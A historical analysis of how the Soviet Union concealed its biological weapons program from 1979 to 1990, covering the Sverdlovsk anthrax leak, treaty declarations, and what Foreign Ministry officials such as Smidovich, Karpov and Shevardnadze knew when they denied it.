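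In September a Dr. Antonov presented the meat story at the review conference in Geneva. A Soviet official there also referred to a report on the outbreak, and the United States asked for a copy. The Soviet government answered early in 1987 with two and a half pages. But in April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues gave much fuller talks to scientists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. In a cable to the Moscow embassy, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), the State Department instructed American diplomats to complain that private audiences were hearing more than the US government. The United States wanted additional, independently verifiable information through official channels.

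The embassy delivered this request on July 8. Androsov, an officer in the Foreign Ministry's international organizations directorate, asked whether it was official and said he would pass it to "the appropriate people", according to the embassy's reply, a State Department cable also titled *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988). On August 11 his colleague Nikita Smidovich handed over a 21-page epidemiological study. According to the State Department's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988), Burgasov wrote it with another of the doctors who had toured the United States and a third specialist, who had since died. Smidovich said the Soviet government had used the study as background material before the American lectures.

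Burgasov had led the Health Ministry team that controlled the medical response in 1979, so he was vouching for his own account, and the Foreign Ministry passed it on.

American opinion remained divided. In May 1988 CIA analysts called the Soviet story a fabrication. They found some details strained, such as the claim that most victims were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. According to a State Department cable of February 1988, Meselson said that the explanation was plausible but that its truth was "another question". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

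### How investigators proved the leak

Boris Yeltsin was Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. In May he said publicly that the KGB had later admitted military work was responsible.

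Yeltsin's word was strong evidence, but the physical proof came from a team that Meselson took to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local pathologists had preserved tissue from the victims, as the science site Hayadan recounts. Slides of the area between the lungs showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax, which the meat story could not explain. The investigators then mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had been within a narrow strip running southeast from Compound 19, matching the wind records. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s also removed Meselson's original objection by showing that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to produce symptoms. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in the journal *Science* in 1994 that the victims had died from spores that escaped from the military site.

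People who had worked in the Soviet program later said the immediate cause was that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter at the anthrax production plant.

Specialists still disagree about how much anthrax escaped. Meselson's group estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that could have come from lawful defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds, and Alibek maintained that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The physical evidence from Sverdlovsk is therefore stronger proof that the Soviet explanation was false than that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Proof of the breach comes mainly from people who worked in the program.

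Some of the accusers' claims were also wrong. No one has shown that there was an explosion, and early reports of a thousand or more deaths were far too high. In the 1980s the Reagan administration combined the Sverdlovsk charge with a claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators eventually found the yellow rain claim unsubstantiated. Errors like these gave Soviet officials something they could truthfully deny. As late as 1998, General Valentin Yevstigneyev ridiculed the idea that a bomb had gone off at Compound 19, and said that a computer analysis had favored a different explanation, sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

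### What Moscow declared

The Soviet delegation to the 1986 review conference proposed adding a verification protocol to the BWC. The conference agreed only to a yearly exchange of data on certain biological facilities. Nobody would check these confidence-building declarations, so they depended on each government describing its own laboratories honestly.

Moscow submitted its first declaration in October 1987. It listed two military institutes that specialized in defense against biological attack: the military medicine institute in Leningrad and the Defense Ministry's microbiology institute, which had sites at Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. Those four sites matched the 15th Directorate's three institutes and, roughly, its Aral Sea test site.

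The declaration was fairly accurate about where the military work took place but false about its purpose. It left out the offensive program and in effect gave other governments the "closed legend" of defensive research. An outsider who compared the list with American intelligence would have found the same places in both, which made the claim of defensive research more believable.

The locations were also vague. The declaration gave street addresses, and in its July 1988 request Washington asked for maps or coordinates, and particularly whether the Sverdlovsk site was in or near Compound 19. Smidovich answered that question in August, but in December Moscow had to correct what he had said about the location. By May 1989 the Americans were asking for further clarification, according to the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989).

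Soviet diplomats used the exchange to make demands of their own. When Smidovich delivered the Sverdlovsk study, he said that Moscow had no obligation to provide it and was doing so in a spirit of openness. He then pointed out that the American declaration had arrived two months late, and asked for fuller information on every laboratory that did biological defense research under contract to the Pentagon. The complaint about lateness was fair on its face, but it also let the Soviet Union appear to be the more conscientious member, because a government could meet every deadline with a false declaration. The Americans replied in May 1989 that they would consider exchanging more data step by step, beginning with lists of published research papers.

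### The Inter-Agency Commission

By the late 1980s the Soviet government had a standing body, the Inter-Agency Commission, that dealt with American complaints. The fullest account of it comes from Ken Alibek, who joined as Biopreparat's representative after becoming its first deputy director in 1988. The commission met at the Foreign Ministry, and its official job was to advise the minister on arms control. According to Alibek and Handelman, it spent most of its time answering American charges of treaty violations. By 1989 there were so many charges that it had to meet almost every month.

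Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Petrovsky was the chairman, and Smidovich sometimes took his place. Every state organization involved in the weapons program had a representative, including the 15th Directorate, the Defense Ministry, the VPK, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat. The representatives introduced themselves as experts in biological defense. Nobody had officially told Petrovsky or anyone else at the ministry that the program existed, though it seemed to Alibek that many senior officials there had guessed.

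Alibek describes how the commission dealt with an American note alleging that there was a biological weapons facility at Omutninsk, in the Kirov region. Smidovich, who was chairing that day, put the allegation to the members. Yevstigneyev, then commander of the 15th Directorate, acted shocked and called it nonsense, saying that the only facilities in the Kirov region were for developing vaccines. Everyone then looked at Alibek, who gave the site's cover story, that Omutninsk made biological pesticides. Smidovich pressed him for the truth, and Alibek insisted that he was telling it.

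After such a discussion, the "biological defense" specialists helped write the reply, and the Foreign Ministry sent it to the Americans. Alibek writes that the replies were precise and professional, and that each was "a lie from top to bottom."

The commission had a senior diplomat in charge and technical experts from the army, industry and science. It met regularly and produced a written answer to each complaint. A government that honestly wanted to know whether it was obeying the BWC might have set up something very similar. But every member who knew enough to judge an answer had a stake in the program. Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences did weapons research, though the Academy might have looked independent. When Yevstigneyev and Alibek both denied the charge about Omutninsk, the chairman was hearing from two separate organizations, one military and one nominally civilian. Their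 agreement would normally have counted as confirmation, but both men were keeping to their cover stories.

The diplomats had no practical way to check what they were told. They could not inspect Omutninsk on their own authority, and the KGB held the institutes' records. Smidovich knew more about the American side than about his own. In May 1988 he had toured the US Army's main institute for biological defense with a delegation of Soviet scientists. Describing the program's men as defense experts also helped to discourage questions, since it explained why they knew so much about dangerous diseases and why they could not discuss their work in detail.

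The arrangement also gave the program advance warning. American notes named particular places, so the officials who ran them learned at the commission what Washington suspected and could prepare. Alibek was in charge of preparing for possible inspections. A task force with the equivalent of $400,000 drew up plans for a fictional defense plant with very strict safety rules, so that officials could explain why Soviet laboratories had so much high-security space. By 1988 Biopreparat had produced a manual of questions that foreign inspectors might ask, with answers for employees to memorize. The head of the institute that housed the task force warned Alibek that only the most gullible visitor would believe some of these explanations. Alibek rejected his report and told him to keep working.

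Alibek is the only witness to most of this. He wrote about ten years after the events, and nobody can check the conversations he reconstructs. American cables from 1988 and 1989 support parts of his account. In them, Smidovich handles the subject for the Foreign Ministry, his colleague passes a request on to unnamed others, and the answer comes back from officials who had managed the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But the cables do not mention the commission. Alibek's account also begins in 1988, so it cannot show whether the ministry prepared its March 1980 reply in the same way.

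The commission could manage accusations as long as the Soviet state controlled the evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, ended that control when he defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors then delivered a joint démarche to Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, saying that their governments had new information about Soviet violations. Alibek dates the meeting to late 1989, which may be some months too early, because the draft *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (Shevardnadze, 1990) dates the American secretary of state's questions to May and July 1990.

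Chernyaev told the ambassadors he could think of three possibilities: their information was wrong, Gorbachev knew about the matter and had not told him, or neither he nor Gorbachev knew. He promised to look into it. The head of the VPK was assigned to prepare a reply, and Biopreparat wrote most of the draft.

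## How much did the diplomats know?

No one has shown that any Soviet agency officially briefed the Foreign Ministry on the biological weapons program before 1990, but some of the ministry's diplomats suspected the truth by the end of the 1980s. In 1990 Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, both helped give foreign governments answers that they had good reason to know were false.

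The word "uninformed" is too broad to capture these differences, so it helps to separate four states of knowledge. A diplomat was "not told" if nobody had informed him of the program and there is no known evidence that he privately doubted the official account. He was "suspecting" if he disbelieved some or all of that account but had no confirmation. He was "told in part" if he had received some of the facts, possibly mixed with false ones. He was "knowingly helping to deceive" if he gave or approved a statement he knew to be untrue. The same diplomat could pass through all four states in a few years, so each judgment about him needs a date.

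### The 1970s and early 1980s

There is little evidence of what the diplomats knew in the treaty's first years. Andrei Gromyko signed the BWC as foreign minister in 1972, but he joined the Politburo only in 1973, after the leadership had decided to expand the program. In slides for CISSM, Leitenberg cites Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat and former adviser to Gromyko who defected to the United States in 1978, on Gromyko and the Defense Ministry. He uses Shevchenko to support the view that Moscow saw a chance to gain a one-sided advantage once the Americans had stopped their own program, and he calls the Soviet conduct "pure cynical deception".

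On that reading, Gromyko signed a treaty that he knew the generals did not intend to keep. Shevchenko had worked closely enough with him to hear such things. But he was a defector telling his story during the Cold War, when American readers were ready to believe the worst of Moscow. Even if Shevchenko was right, Gromyko could have known what the generals intended without learning about the institutes that later carried it out, since most of Biopreparat did not yet exist in April 1972.

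Viktor Komplektov, who delivered the tainted-meat explanation to the American embassy in March 1980, may well have believed it. Boris Yeltsin, the region's party chief, came to believe that the KGB and the military had lied even to him. If they had, they had little reason to tell the truth to a diplomat in Moscow.

It is harder to tell how much Viktor Israelyan knew. He was the chief Soviet delegate to the disarmament committee in Geneva in 1980. *Fighting anthrax: a cold warrior's confession* (Israelyan 2002) appeared after Yeltsin had admitted the leak and Meselson's team had published the proof. Regret expressed in 2002 is poor evidence of what he knew in 1980, unless he also explains when he learned it.

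### Conversations at the ministry

The main witness for the late 1980s is Ken Alibek, who represented Biopreparat on the Inter-Agency Commission. He said that nobody had officially told the foreign ministry about the program. Even Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, was "kept out of the loop", according to Alibek and Handelman. Alibek thought it obvious that the program could not tell diplomats they were taking part in a cover-up.

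His best example of a diplomat who had guessed is Nikita Smidovich. When Alibek gave the pesticide story about Omutninsk, Smidovich grinned and said, "I'm not stupid." Alibek insisted, and Smidovich shook his head and told the program's representatives, in coarser language, not to lie to him. They all pretended not to understand.

Smidovich plainly did not believe the pesticide story, but it is less clear what he believed instead. Men who called themselves experts in biological defense had no obvious reason to speak for a pesticide factory, so a clever diplomat could have concluded that Omutninsk was a secret defense plant. That was the inner cover story, the "closed legend". Smidovich may have gone further and guessed that the plant violated the treaty, but his words do not prove it.

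Alibek gives no date for the exchange. He refers to General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who was in the room, as commander of the 15th Directorate, a post he elsewhere says Yevstigneyev took over in 1990. Either the conversation took place at the very beginning of that year, just before the commission changed chairmen, or Alibek used a title the general received later. If it took place in 1990, it shows what Smidovich suspected after Vladimir Pasechnik defected, but little about the years before.

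There is some evidence from 1987, but it is mixed. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a speech that Smidovich wrote for Shevardnadze to give in Geneva on August 6. In it, Shevardnadze announced that Moscow would accept inspections "without right of refusal" under a future treaty on chemical weapons. The men who ran the biological program saw at once that this threatened them too. Smidovich later explained that they reasoned that if inspectors "can go everywhere, they will probably get to us as well". On October 2 the Central Committee and the government ordered faster preparations for inspections, so that the program could continue in better-hidden places.

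The simplest explanation for the offer is that the ministry did not know what inspectors might find. But a minister who suspected something might have made the same offer hoping to force a decision about it, or because he thought a chemical treaty would apply only to chemicals. Smidovich's remark shows that he eventually learned how the program's chiefs had reacted, but Hoffman does not say when.

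For Deputy Minister Vladimir Petrovsky, the commission's usual chairman, the only evidence is one brief exchange. Early in 1990 he told the members, smiling broadly, that Karpov would run the next meeting. Alibek assumed that Petrovsky had lost his job and could not see why he was so cheerful. "I'm free of all this now," Petrovsky said. "Thank God." He may have believed that he had been passing on lies, or he may have been tired of answering American complaints every month. Alibek never describes him asking the kind of question that Smidovich asked.

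It is much clearer what Karpov knew. Biopreparat wrote most of the Soviet reply to the American and British protest. The reply conceded that outsiders might find some Soviet activities suspicious, but maintained that all the research was for defense. It needed the signatures of the leading ministers, and Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, collected all of them except Shevardnadze's. Officials then decided that Karpov could sign instead, because he headed the foreign ministry's disarmament department, and Alibek took him the document.

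Karpov read it through and told Alibek that he saw a troubled future ahead of him. Alibek protested that he was only the courier. Karpov answered that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and added, "I know that none of what's written here is true." When Alibek claimed not to understand, Karpov cut him off and signed.

Unlike Smidovich, Karpov rejected the inner cover story. The paper on his desk already admitted to secret research and called it defensive, so when he said that none of it was true, he was saying that the work was offensive. He signed anyway, so if Alibek reports the conversation accurately, Karpov was knowingly helping to deceive.

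Documents support at least part of this. In January 1990, after the ministry had circulated a draft that proposed slightly more openness, two members of the Central Committee's staff complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons (Hoffman published their memo in translation). They would hardly have complained if he had no such information. But his information may have been limited to the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the arguments over how to explain it, so it is safer to describe him as "told in part" as of that January.

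### The four who knew

Alibek and Handelman name only four senior leaders who were fully aware of the program: Mikhail Gorbachev, KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM list the same four as the people who "know everything". Shevardnadze is on neither list, although he was a full member of the Politburo and close to Gorbachev.

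The two lists agree, but they may not be independent evidence. The slides cite no source for the four names and quote Alibek's book on other points, so both lists could come from him. But Leitenberg also interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff and former Foreign Ministry officials, so the lists could be independent.

An official could know a good deal about the program without knowing everything. Leitenberg adds that the VPK presumably knew as well, and it must have, since its biological weapons directorate monitored Biopreparat's projects. Alibek thought Shevardnadze probably shared the suspicions common among his senior staff.

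Gorbachev is on the list, but he may not have known literally "everything". Alibek says he saw a five-year plan for biological weapons that Gorbachev had signed in February 1986. Anatoly Chernyaev, perhaps Gorbachev's closest aide, confirmed to Hoffman that Gorbachev knew the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, but said the military had promised Gorbachev to close the program and had not done it. Leitenberg finds that the Politburo's papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program, and adds that military officials habitually lied to him. In slides for a talk about his book *The Dead Hand*, Hoffman (2011) lists "Didn't know full details" first among the possible reasons why Gorbachev failed to stop the work.

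These accounts agree reasonably well if Gorbachev knew that the program existed and was illegal, but depended on its managers for the rest. He would still have known enough to recognize that his own denials were false. The program's managers, such as Kalinin and Yevstigneyev, were more likely to have known everything than the politicians above them.

### When did Shevardnadze find out?

Shevardnadze became foreign minister in 1985. The earliest he might have learned about the program is November 18, 1986, when the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved a measure on biological weapons facilities. Hoffman argues that Gorbachev must have known of the measure, because the Politburo led the Central Committee. The same argument applies less strongly to Shevardnadze, who was one of many Politburo members and had no responsibility for weapons. Politburo papers also called the subject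 "special problems", a phrase he would have needed someone to explain.

The next occasion was July 27, 1989, three months before Pasechnik defected, when Kalinin briefed a Politburo commission on the costs of different weapons. He said that where conventional weapons cost $2,000, nuclear ones cost $800, chemical ones $60 and biological ones $1. Anyone who heard this would have known that the program was not about vaccines. The figures come from notes by Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee staff member whose papers are the main documentary source for these years.

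Hoffman does not list the audience in his slides, but the Foreign Ministry regularly took part in arms control discussions. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007), the archive's guide to the collection, describes a working group called the "Piaterka", or Five. It brought together the Foreign Ministry, the Defense Ministry, the KGB, the VPK and the Central Committee, and usually 30 to 40 people attended. A Politburo commission that officials called the "Big Piaterka" sat above it. If Kalinin addressed this body, Shevardnadze or one of his deputies could have heard him. Proof that one of them attended would date the ministry's official knowledge most of a year earlier.

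Shevardnadze also regularly prepared arms control positions with men who could have told him about the program. Zaikov, Kryuchkov and Yazov were three of the four people who supposedly knew everything, and the collection includes an August 1990 paper on nuclear and space weapons that they and Shevardnadze sent jointly to Gorbachev.

Alibek heard from Kalinin that Shevardnadze was furious when the American and British protest arrived. People said he had gone straight to Gorbachev to demand an explanation, because he did not like learning from foreigners what his own government was doing. The story is third-hand, but it is somewhat more believable because Kalinin despised Shevardnadze and had no reason to invent a story that made him look honest. Even if the story is true, Shevardnadze may already have suspected something. He could have been angry because a suspicion had been confirmed, or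 because the matter had become an embarrassment abroad.

The record is much firmer from May 1990. On May 14 the American and British ambassadors took their protest to Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, among others, and he made detailed notes. On May 15 Zaikov sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze a letter about the program. The letter was selective and partly false, and according to the CISSM slides it also claimed that the Americans were doing the same thing. But it disclosed that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had 12 "recipes", the program's word for weapons formulas, and the means to use them. Any reader who knew what the treaty banned could have recognized this as a violation.

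Two days later Shevardnadze took James Baker, the American secretary of state, to a monastery outside Moscow. In the car, with only interpreters present, Baker gave him a paper on the program. As Baker remembered it, Shevardnadze said that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". If Shevardnadze had read Zaikov's letter by then, this was untrue, or at best evasive, but he was a busy minister and may not have read it yet.

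Shevardnadze no longer had that excuse on August 1, when his talking points for another meeting with Baker included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Officials had prepared the talking points in Zaikov's office in the last days of July. Shevardnadze might have defended the sentence as a claim only about stocks, which the military had begun destroying in late 1989, but the treaty also banned development and production, and Leitenberg's slides indicate that production continued.

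Shevardnadze came close to admitting the deception in his memoirs. He wrote, according to Hoffman, that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that "Lying is always unproductive". He did not say what he had known or when. Leitenberg's slides suggest that Shevardnadze had to make a special effort in 1990 to get more information for his dealings with Baker, so he probably never had a full picture, though he did not need one to know that the denial was false.

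The table gives the most likely state for each official at each date.

| Official | Date | State of knowledge | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromyko | 1972 | Knowingly helping to deceive, if Shevchenko is right | Shevchenko on Gromyko and the Defense Ministry | CISSM |
| Komplektov | March 1980 | Not told, as far as is known | Delivered the meat story under instructions | American embassy telegram |
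| Smidovich | Between 1988 and early 1990 | Suspecting | "I'm not stupid" | Alibek and Handelman |
| Petrovsky | Early 1990 | Suspecting, on weak evidence | Relief at leaving the commission | Alibek and Handelman |
| Karpov | January 1990 | Told in part | Complaint that he had "no right to disclose" | Hoffman |
| Karpov | Reply to the protest, 1990 | Knowingly helping to deceive | Signed a text he called untrue | Alibek and Handelman |
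| Bessmertnykh | May 14, 1990 | Told in part, by foreign ambassadors | His notes on the protest | Hoffman |
| Shevardnadze | Before the protest | Not told; may have suspected | Left out of the group that knew | Alibek and Handelman |
| Shevardnadze | May 15, 1990 | Told in part | Zaikov's letter | Hoffman |
| Shevardnadze | August 1, 1990 | Knowingly helping to deceive | Talking points; remark in his memoirs | Hoffman |

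### How far to trust the witnesses

Much of the table comes from Alibek, and at least one of his dates is wrong. He dates the American and British protest to late 1989 and the draft reply to February 1990. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the protest came in mid-March 1990, though his earlier slides put it in May. Bessmertnykh's notes settle the date as May 14, because he made them at the time.

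Alibek places the protest, the reply and a long internal argument before a decree that Gorbachev issued on May 5, 1990, but if the documents are right, the protest arrived nine days after the decree. Alibek may have dated the whole sequence several months too early, or he may have merged the answer to an earlier American complaint with the answer to this one. It is therefore uncertain when Karpov signed and which paper he signed. But Karpov was dealing with the subject by January 1990, and on either date he would have known that the statement he signed was false.

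Alibek's claim about missiles raises a different doubt. His book opens with a 1988 meeting at which officers planned to load disease agents onto the SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile, and he writes that nobody had considered using it this way before. Leitenberg rejects this. According to the CISSM slides, work on such a warhead began in the 1970s, stalled and was never completed. American intelligence agencies do not believe the weapon existed. Alibek did not mention the plan when American officials debriefed him, which is a serious mark against the memoir because the plan is its most frightening claim.

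Alibek also seems to have exaggerated the success of his own work. He compared the output of the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk to that of Coca-Cola. Sergei Popov, a scientist at another Biopreparat institute, told Hoffman that the factory had "huge problems" and that its fermenters sometimes yielded no anthrax at all.

Both of these errors make the program, and Alibek's part in it, look more formidable. In the Foreign Ministry scenes, by contrast, he is an unconvincing liar whom the diplomats see through, and he describes himself carrying "a portfolio of lies" across Moscow. People do not usually invent stories like that to impress readers, although a writer may sharpen the dialogue. The Katayev papers independently confirm that Karpov handled biological weapons issues for the ministry in these months. It is reasonable to trust Alibek on who suspected what, but not on dates or exact wording.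 Leitenberg's slides repeat Karpov's remark, but they take it from Alibek's book, so they are not independent evidence that he said it.

Katayev's papers are especially valuable because officials wrote them at the time and did not expect outsiders to read them. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* (2009) reports Hoffman's description of Katayev as having a "front row seat" in discussions of the arms race. But Katayev was a missile designer by training, and the collection holds only what he happened to keep. Some of the documents are drafts. Others, like Zaikov's letter, contain deliberate falsehoods, so they are better evidence of what a minister received than of what was true. Hoffman writes that Shevardnadze was aware of the concealment "in the years" of Gorbachev's reforms, but the documents he published on it start only in December 1989. They support his claim for 1990 but not for the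 years before.

The diplomats had a strong reason to plead ignorance. Anyone who admitted to having known would also be admitting that he had lied to foreign colleagues, many of whom he still had to deal with after 1991. A diplomat who had only suspected could truthfully say that nobody had told him, without mentioning his suspicions. Statements against the speaker's own interest, such as Shevardnadze's partial admission, are therefore stronger evidence than any number of denials.

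### Is a diplomat who suspects uninformed?

Under the American criminal law doctrine of willful blindness, a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as having known it. The doctrine fits Petrovsky better than Smidovich. Smidovich asked a direct question in front of the whole commission, and the program's representatives lied to him. As far as Alibek's account shows, Petrovsky never asked, although he had more authority than Smidovich and could have taken the question to Shevardnadze, who saw Zaikov and Yazov regularly.

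The diplomats could ask about the program, but they could not check what its staff told them. A diplomat who suspected that Omutninsk was a weapons plant could not have said which agents it made or who had ordered them. The ministry therefore knew too little to govern the program, since it could not have corrected a treaty declaration or proposed closing a particular building based only on suspicion.

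A diplomat could refuse to vouch for an answer on suspicion alone. The diplomats' doubts also rested on more than instinct, because they had read years of American notes naming particular places. Refusing would have been risky and perhaps futile, since when Shevardnadze held back, Kalinin only had to find another signature. But a diplomat who thought a reply was probably false, and still sent it to another government as the truth, was responsible for that choice even though others had hidden the proof from him.

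Even fully briefed diplomats might not have answered honestly. In the same years the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a location that broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The leadership knew this. Katayev admitted the violation in an internal note of December 1986, which Hoffman quotes, while in public Moscow maintained that the radar tracked objects in space. In November 1987 the ministers of the "Big Five", which included the Foreign Ministry, recommended pressing for American concessions in return for giving up the radar. They did not propose admitting the breach. American satellites could see the radar, whereas the biological program could still be hidden. But diplomats who knew about the radar violation had gone on defending it.

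## Could the Foreign Ministry change anything once it knew?

Once its senior officials knew, the Foreign Ministry could do a little more, but only about the civilian half of the program. From 1990 to 1994, Soviet and then Russian diplomats helped bring foreign inspectors into Biopreparat's institutes, and in 1992 they gave the United Nations a written admission that the program had existed. They never got anyone into the Defense Ministry's laboratories. Most of the pressure came from foreign governments, so it is hard to tell what the ministry could have achieved alone. Its clearest attempt to act on its own initiative, in January 1990, failed within a week.

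### A treaty on other weapons

By November 1986 the Soviet leadership was discussing what to do about its biological weapons. Leitenberg writes in the CISSM slides that he was surprised to find this in the Kremlin papers, and that talks on a separate treaty to ban chemical weapons had prompted the discussion. That treaty would probably bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The leaders set an 18-month period for destroying all the biological stockpiles and weapon-filling lines, but allowed advanced research to continue.

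Their choice of what to destroy suggests that they cared at least as much about concealment as about compliance. Unlike a laboratory that studies dangerous bacteria, a stock of germ bombs has no peaceful explanation. Without the stocks, the Soviet Union would have looked much more like a country with a large defensive program, and it could still have made new weapons later.

Even this limited order was not carried out on time. Its eighteen months would have run from November 1986 to May 1988, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions into 1990. Leitenberg told Congress that destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Production also continued, and officials expected it to last until mid-1991. Since the military could delay a Politburo order for so long, it was unlikely to act on a request from the Foreign Ministry.

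There is no sign that diplomats took part in these deliberations, but they influenced them by negotiating the chemical treaty. The prospect of inspectors looking for chemical weapons worried the program's protectors more than eleven years of membership in the BWC had.

### Six days in January 1990

Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989 while on a business trip to Britain. He gave his first interview to the journalist Mark Urban. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) reports that Pasechnik said he left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. He had worked out the program's aims from top-secret papers he received as an institute director, but said he did not learn that the work broke a treaty until he was in Britain. That claim suits him, and it may or may not be true. If it is, Pasechnik knew what the program was for but not that it broke a treaty, while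 the diplomat Nikita Smidovich knew the treaty in detail but could only guess at the work.

Soviet officials soon realized how much Pasechnik could reveal. According to a note of December 19, 1989, they discussed the Sverdlovsk outbreak at a high level and decided to keep blaming natural causes. The note's author nevertheless hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry tried to change the official position slightly. It sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution that proposed telling Western governments the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The draft also suggested exchanging some information with the United States on this and other questions about biological weapons. Hoffman, who published the memos that followed, calls the proposal a very modest effort.

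Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on January 10. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that there should be no exchange with the Americans, because it would contradict all earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the resolution omitted it. The same draft led two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, to complain that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information.

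Defense Minister Yazov's point about earlier claims was awkward for the ministry, because its diplomats had made most of those claims to other governments. They had been denying the program since 1975, and each denial made it harder to admit anything later. By 1990 Yazov could use those denials as a reason for the diplomats to keep quiet.

The staff members complained about a paper that had gone to 15 people inside the Soviet state. They regarded even that as disclosure. With secrecy that strict, the ministry could not easily look for allies, since it would have had to describe the problem to officials who were not supposed to hear about it.

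The episode is still an imperfect test of what informed diplomats could do. Karpov may have known only part of the truth at this point. He may also have wanted a cover story that would survive Pasechnik's revelations, rather than an honest account. None of the documents Hoffman published shows Shevardnadze defending the draft, so a minister with a seat on the Politburo might have won the argument that his deputy lost.

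### Why Washington and London kept quiet

President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on December 2 and 3, 1989, a few weeks after the defection, and did not raise the subject. The Wilson Center attributes his silence to political reasons. The Berlin Wall had just fallen, Germany's future was undecided, and Gorbachev was losing power at home. When the Americans and British did protest, they did so privately. In his slides, Leitenberg paraphrases their message as "Let's settle quietly" and adds that they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further.

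This judgment was reasonable, because Gorbachev was agreeing to large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, and the men most likely to replace him were worse. Yazov and KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, two of the four leaders who supposedly knew everything about the program, joined the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

But Western leaders' silence also made lying less risky for the Soviet government. Soviet newspapers were by then exposing many of the state's old secrets, but they could not pursue this one if nobody told them about it. Foreign Ministry officials who favored more openness would also have had a stronger case if they could have warned their colleagues of a public scandal. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze could instead deny the charge to a few Western leaders who had already decided not to contradict them in public.

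### The protest of May 1990

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche, telling Alexander Bessmertnykh that they had information about a large, secret program. Leitenberg's slides name a different recipient, Grigory Berdennikov, later a deputy foreign minister of Russia. Both accounts may be right, because the ambassadors took it to more than one official.

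The foreign protest led Gorbachev to request a memo from Lev Zaikov, who was responsible for the weapons industry. Zaikov wrote three pages the next day and addressed them to both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze. The memo is the earliest known document in which a Soviet official explained the program to a foreign minister, and it came eighteen years after Andrei Gromyko signed the BWC. Zaikov's account was selective, and Shevardnadze had no source of his own to check it against. He could only compare it with the paper that James Baker gave him on May 17.

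He could not set the Soviet position in the talks with Baker on his own either. On May 15 he signed a note on that position together with Zaikov, Kryuchkov, Yazov and two others. The CPSU Politburo (1990) approved it the next day, along with directives that set details such as the permitted range of a cruise missile. The note covers strategic arms, Germany, Afghanistan, chemical weapons and cooperation against dangerous diseases, but not biological weapons. The démarche was only a day old when they signed the note, so the omission may mean little. But the note shows how Soviet diplomats got their instructions. A more honest position on biological weapons would probably have needed the signatures of the defense minister and the head of the KGB.

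Under the same directives, Shevardnadze was to confirm that the Soviet Union would tear down the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1990 and 1991, and that it would soon give the Americans a schedule. So these leaders could end a treaty violation. By May 1990 Shevardnadze had information about both violations, so his knowledge probably doesn't explain why they handled the two differently. A more likely reason is that satellites could see the radar, while the biological program's managers still hoped to hide their work.

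### A denial with an invitation attached

The dated documents and conversations from that summer fit together as follows.

| Date in 1990 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | Ambassadors deliver the démarche | Hoffman |
| May 15 | Zaikov writes to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze | Hoffman |
| May 16 | Politburo approves the directives for the talks with Baker | CPSU Politburo |
| May 17 | Baker gives Shevardnadze a paper on the program | Hoffman |
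| June 2 | Bush raises the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David | Hoffman |
| June 8 | Margaret Thatcher tells Gorbachev of her "grave concern" | Hoffman |
| July | Baker gives Shevardnadze a second paper | Hoffman |
| July 27 and 30 | Officials draft the reply in Zaikov's office | Hoffman |
| August 1 | Shevardnadze denies the program to Baker | Hoffman |

Gorbachev was vaguer with Thatcher than Shevardnadze would be with Baker. He told her there were apparently facilities working in this field, "but not quite in this direction".

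Both the draft and the final version of Shevardnadze's talking points survive, and the denial is stronger in the final version. In the draft, Shevardnadze was to tell Baker that the political leadership had looked into the question of compliance. In the final text, *Biological weapons* (1990), he was to add that the leaders had taken "special decisions" and ordered the authorities to comply rigorously. With that addition, he could blame disobedient officials if the Americans later found a violation.

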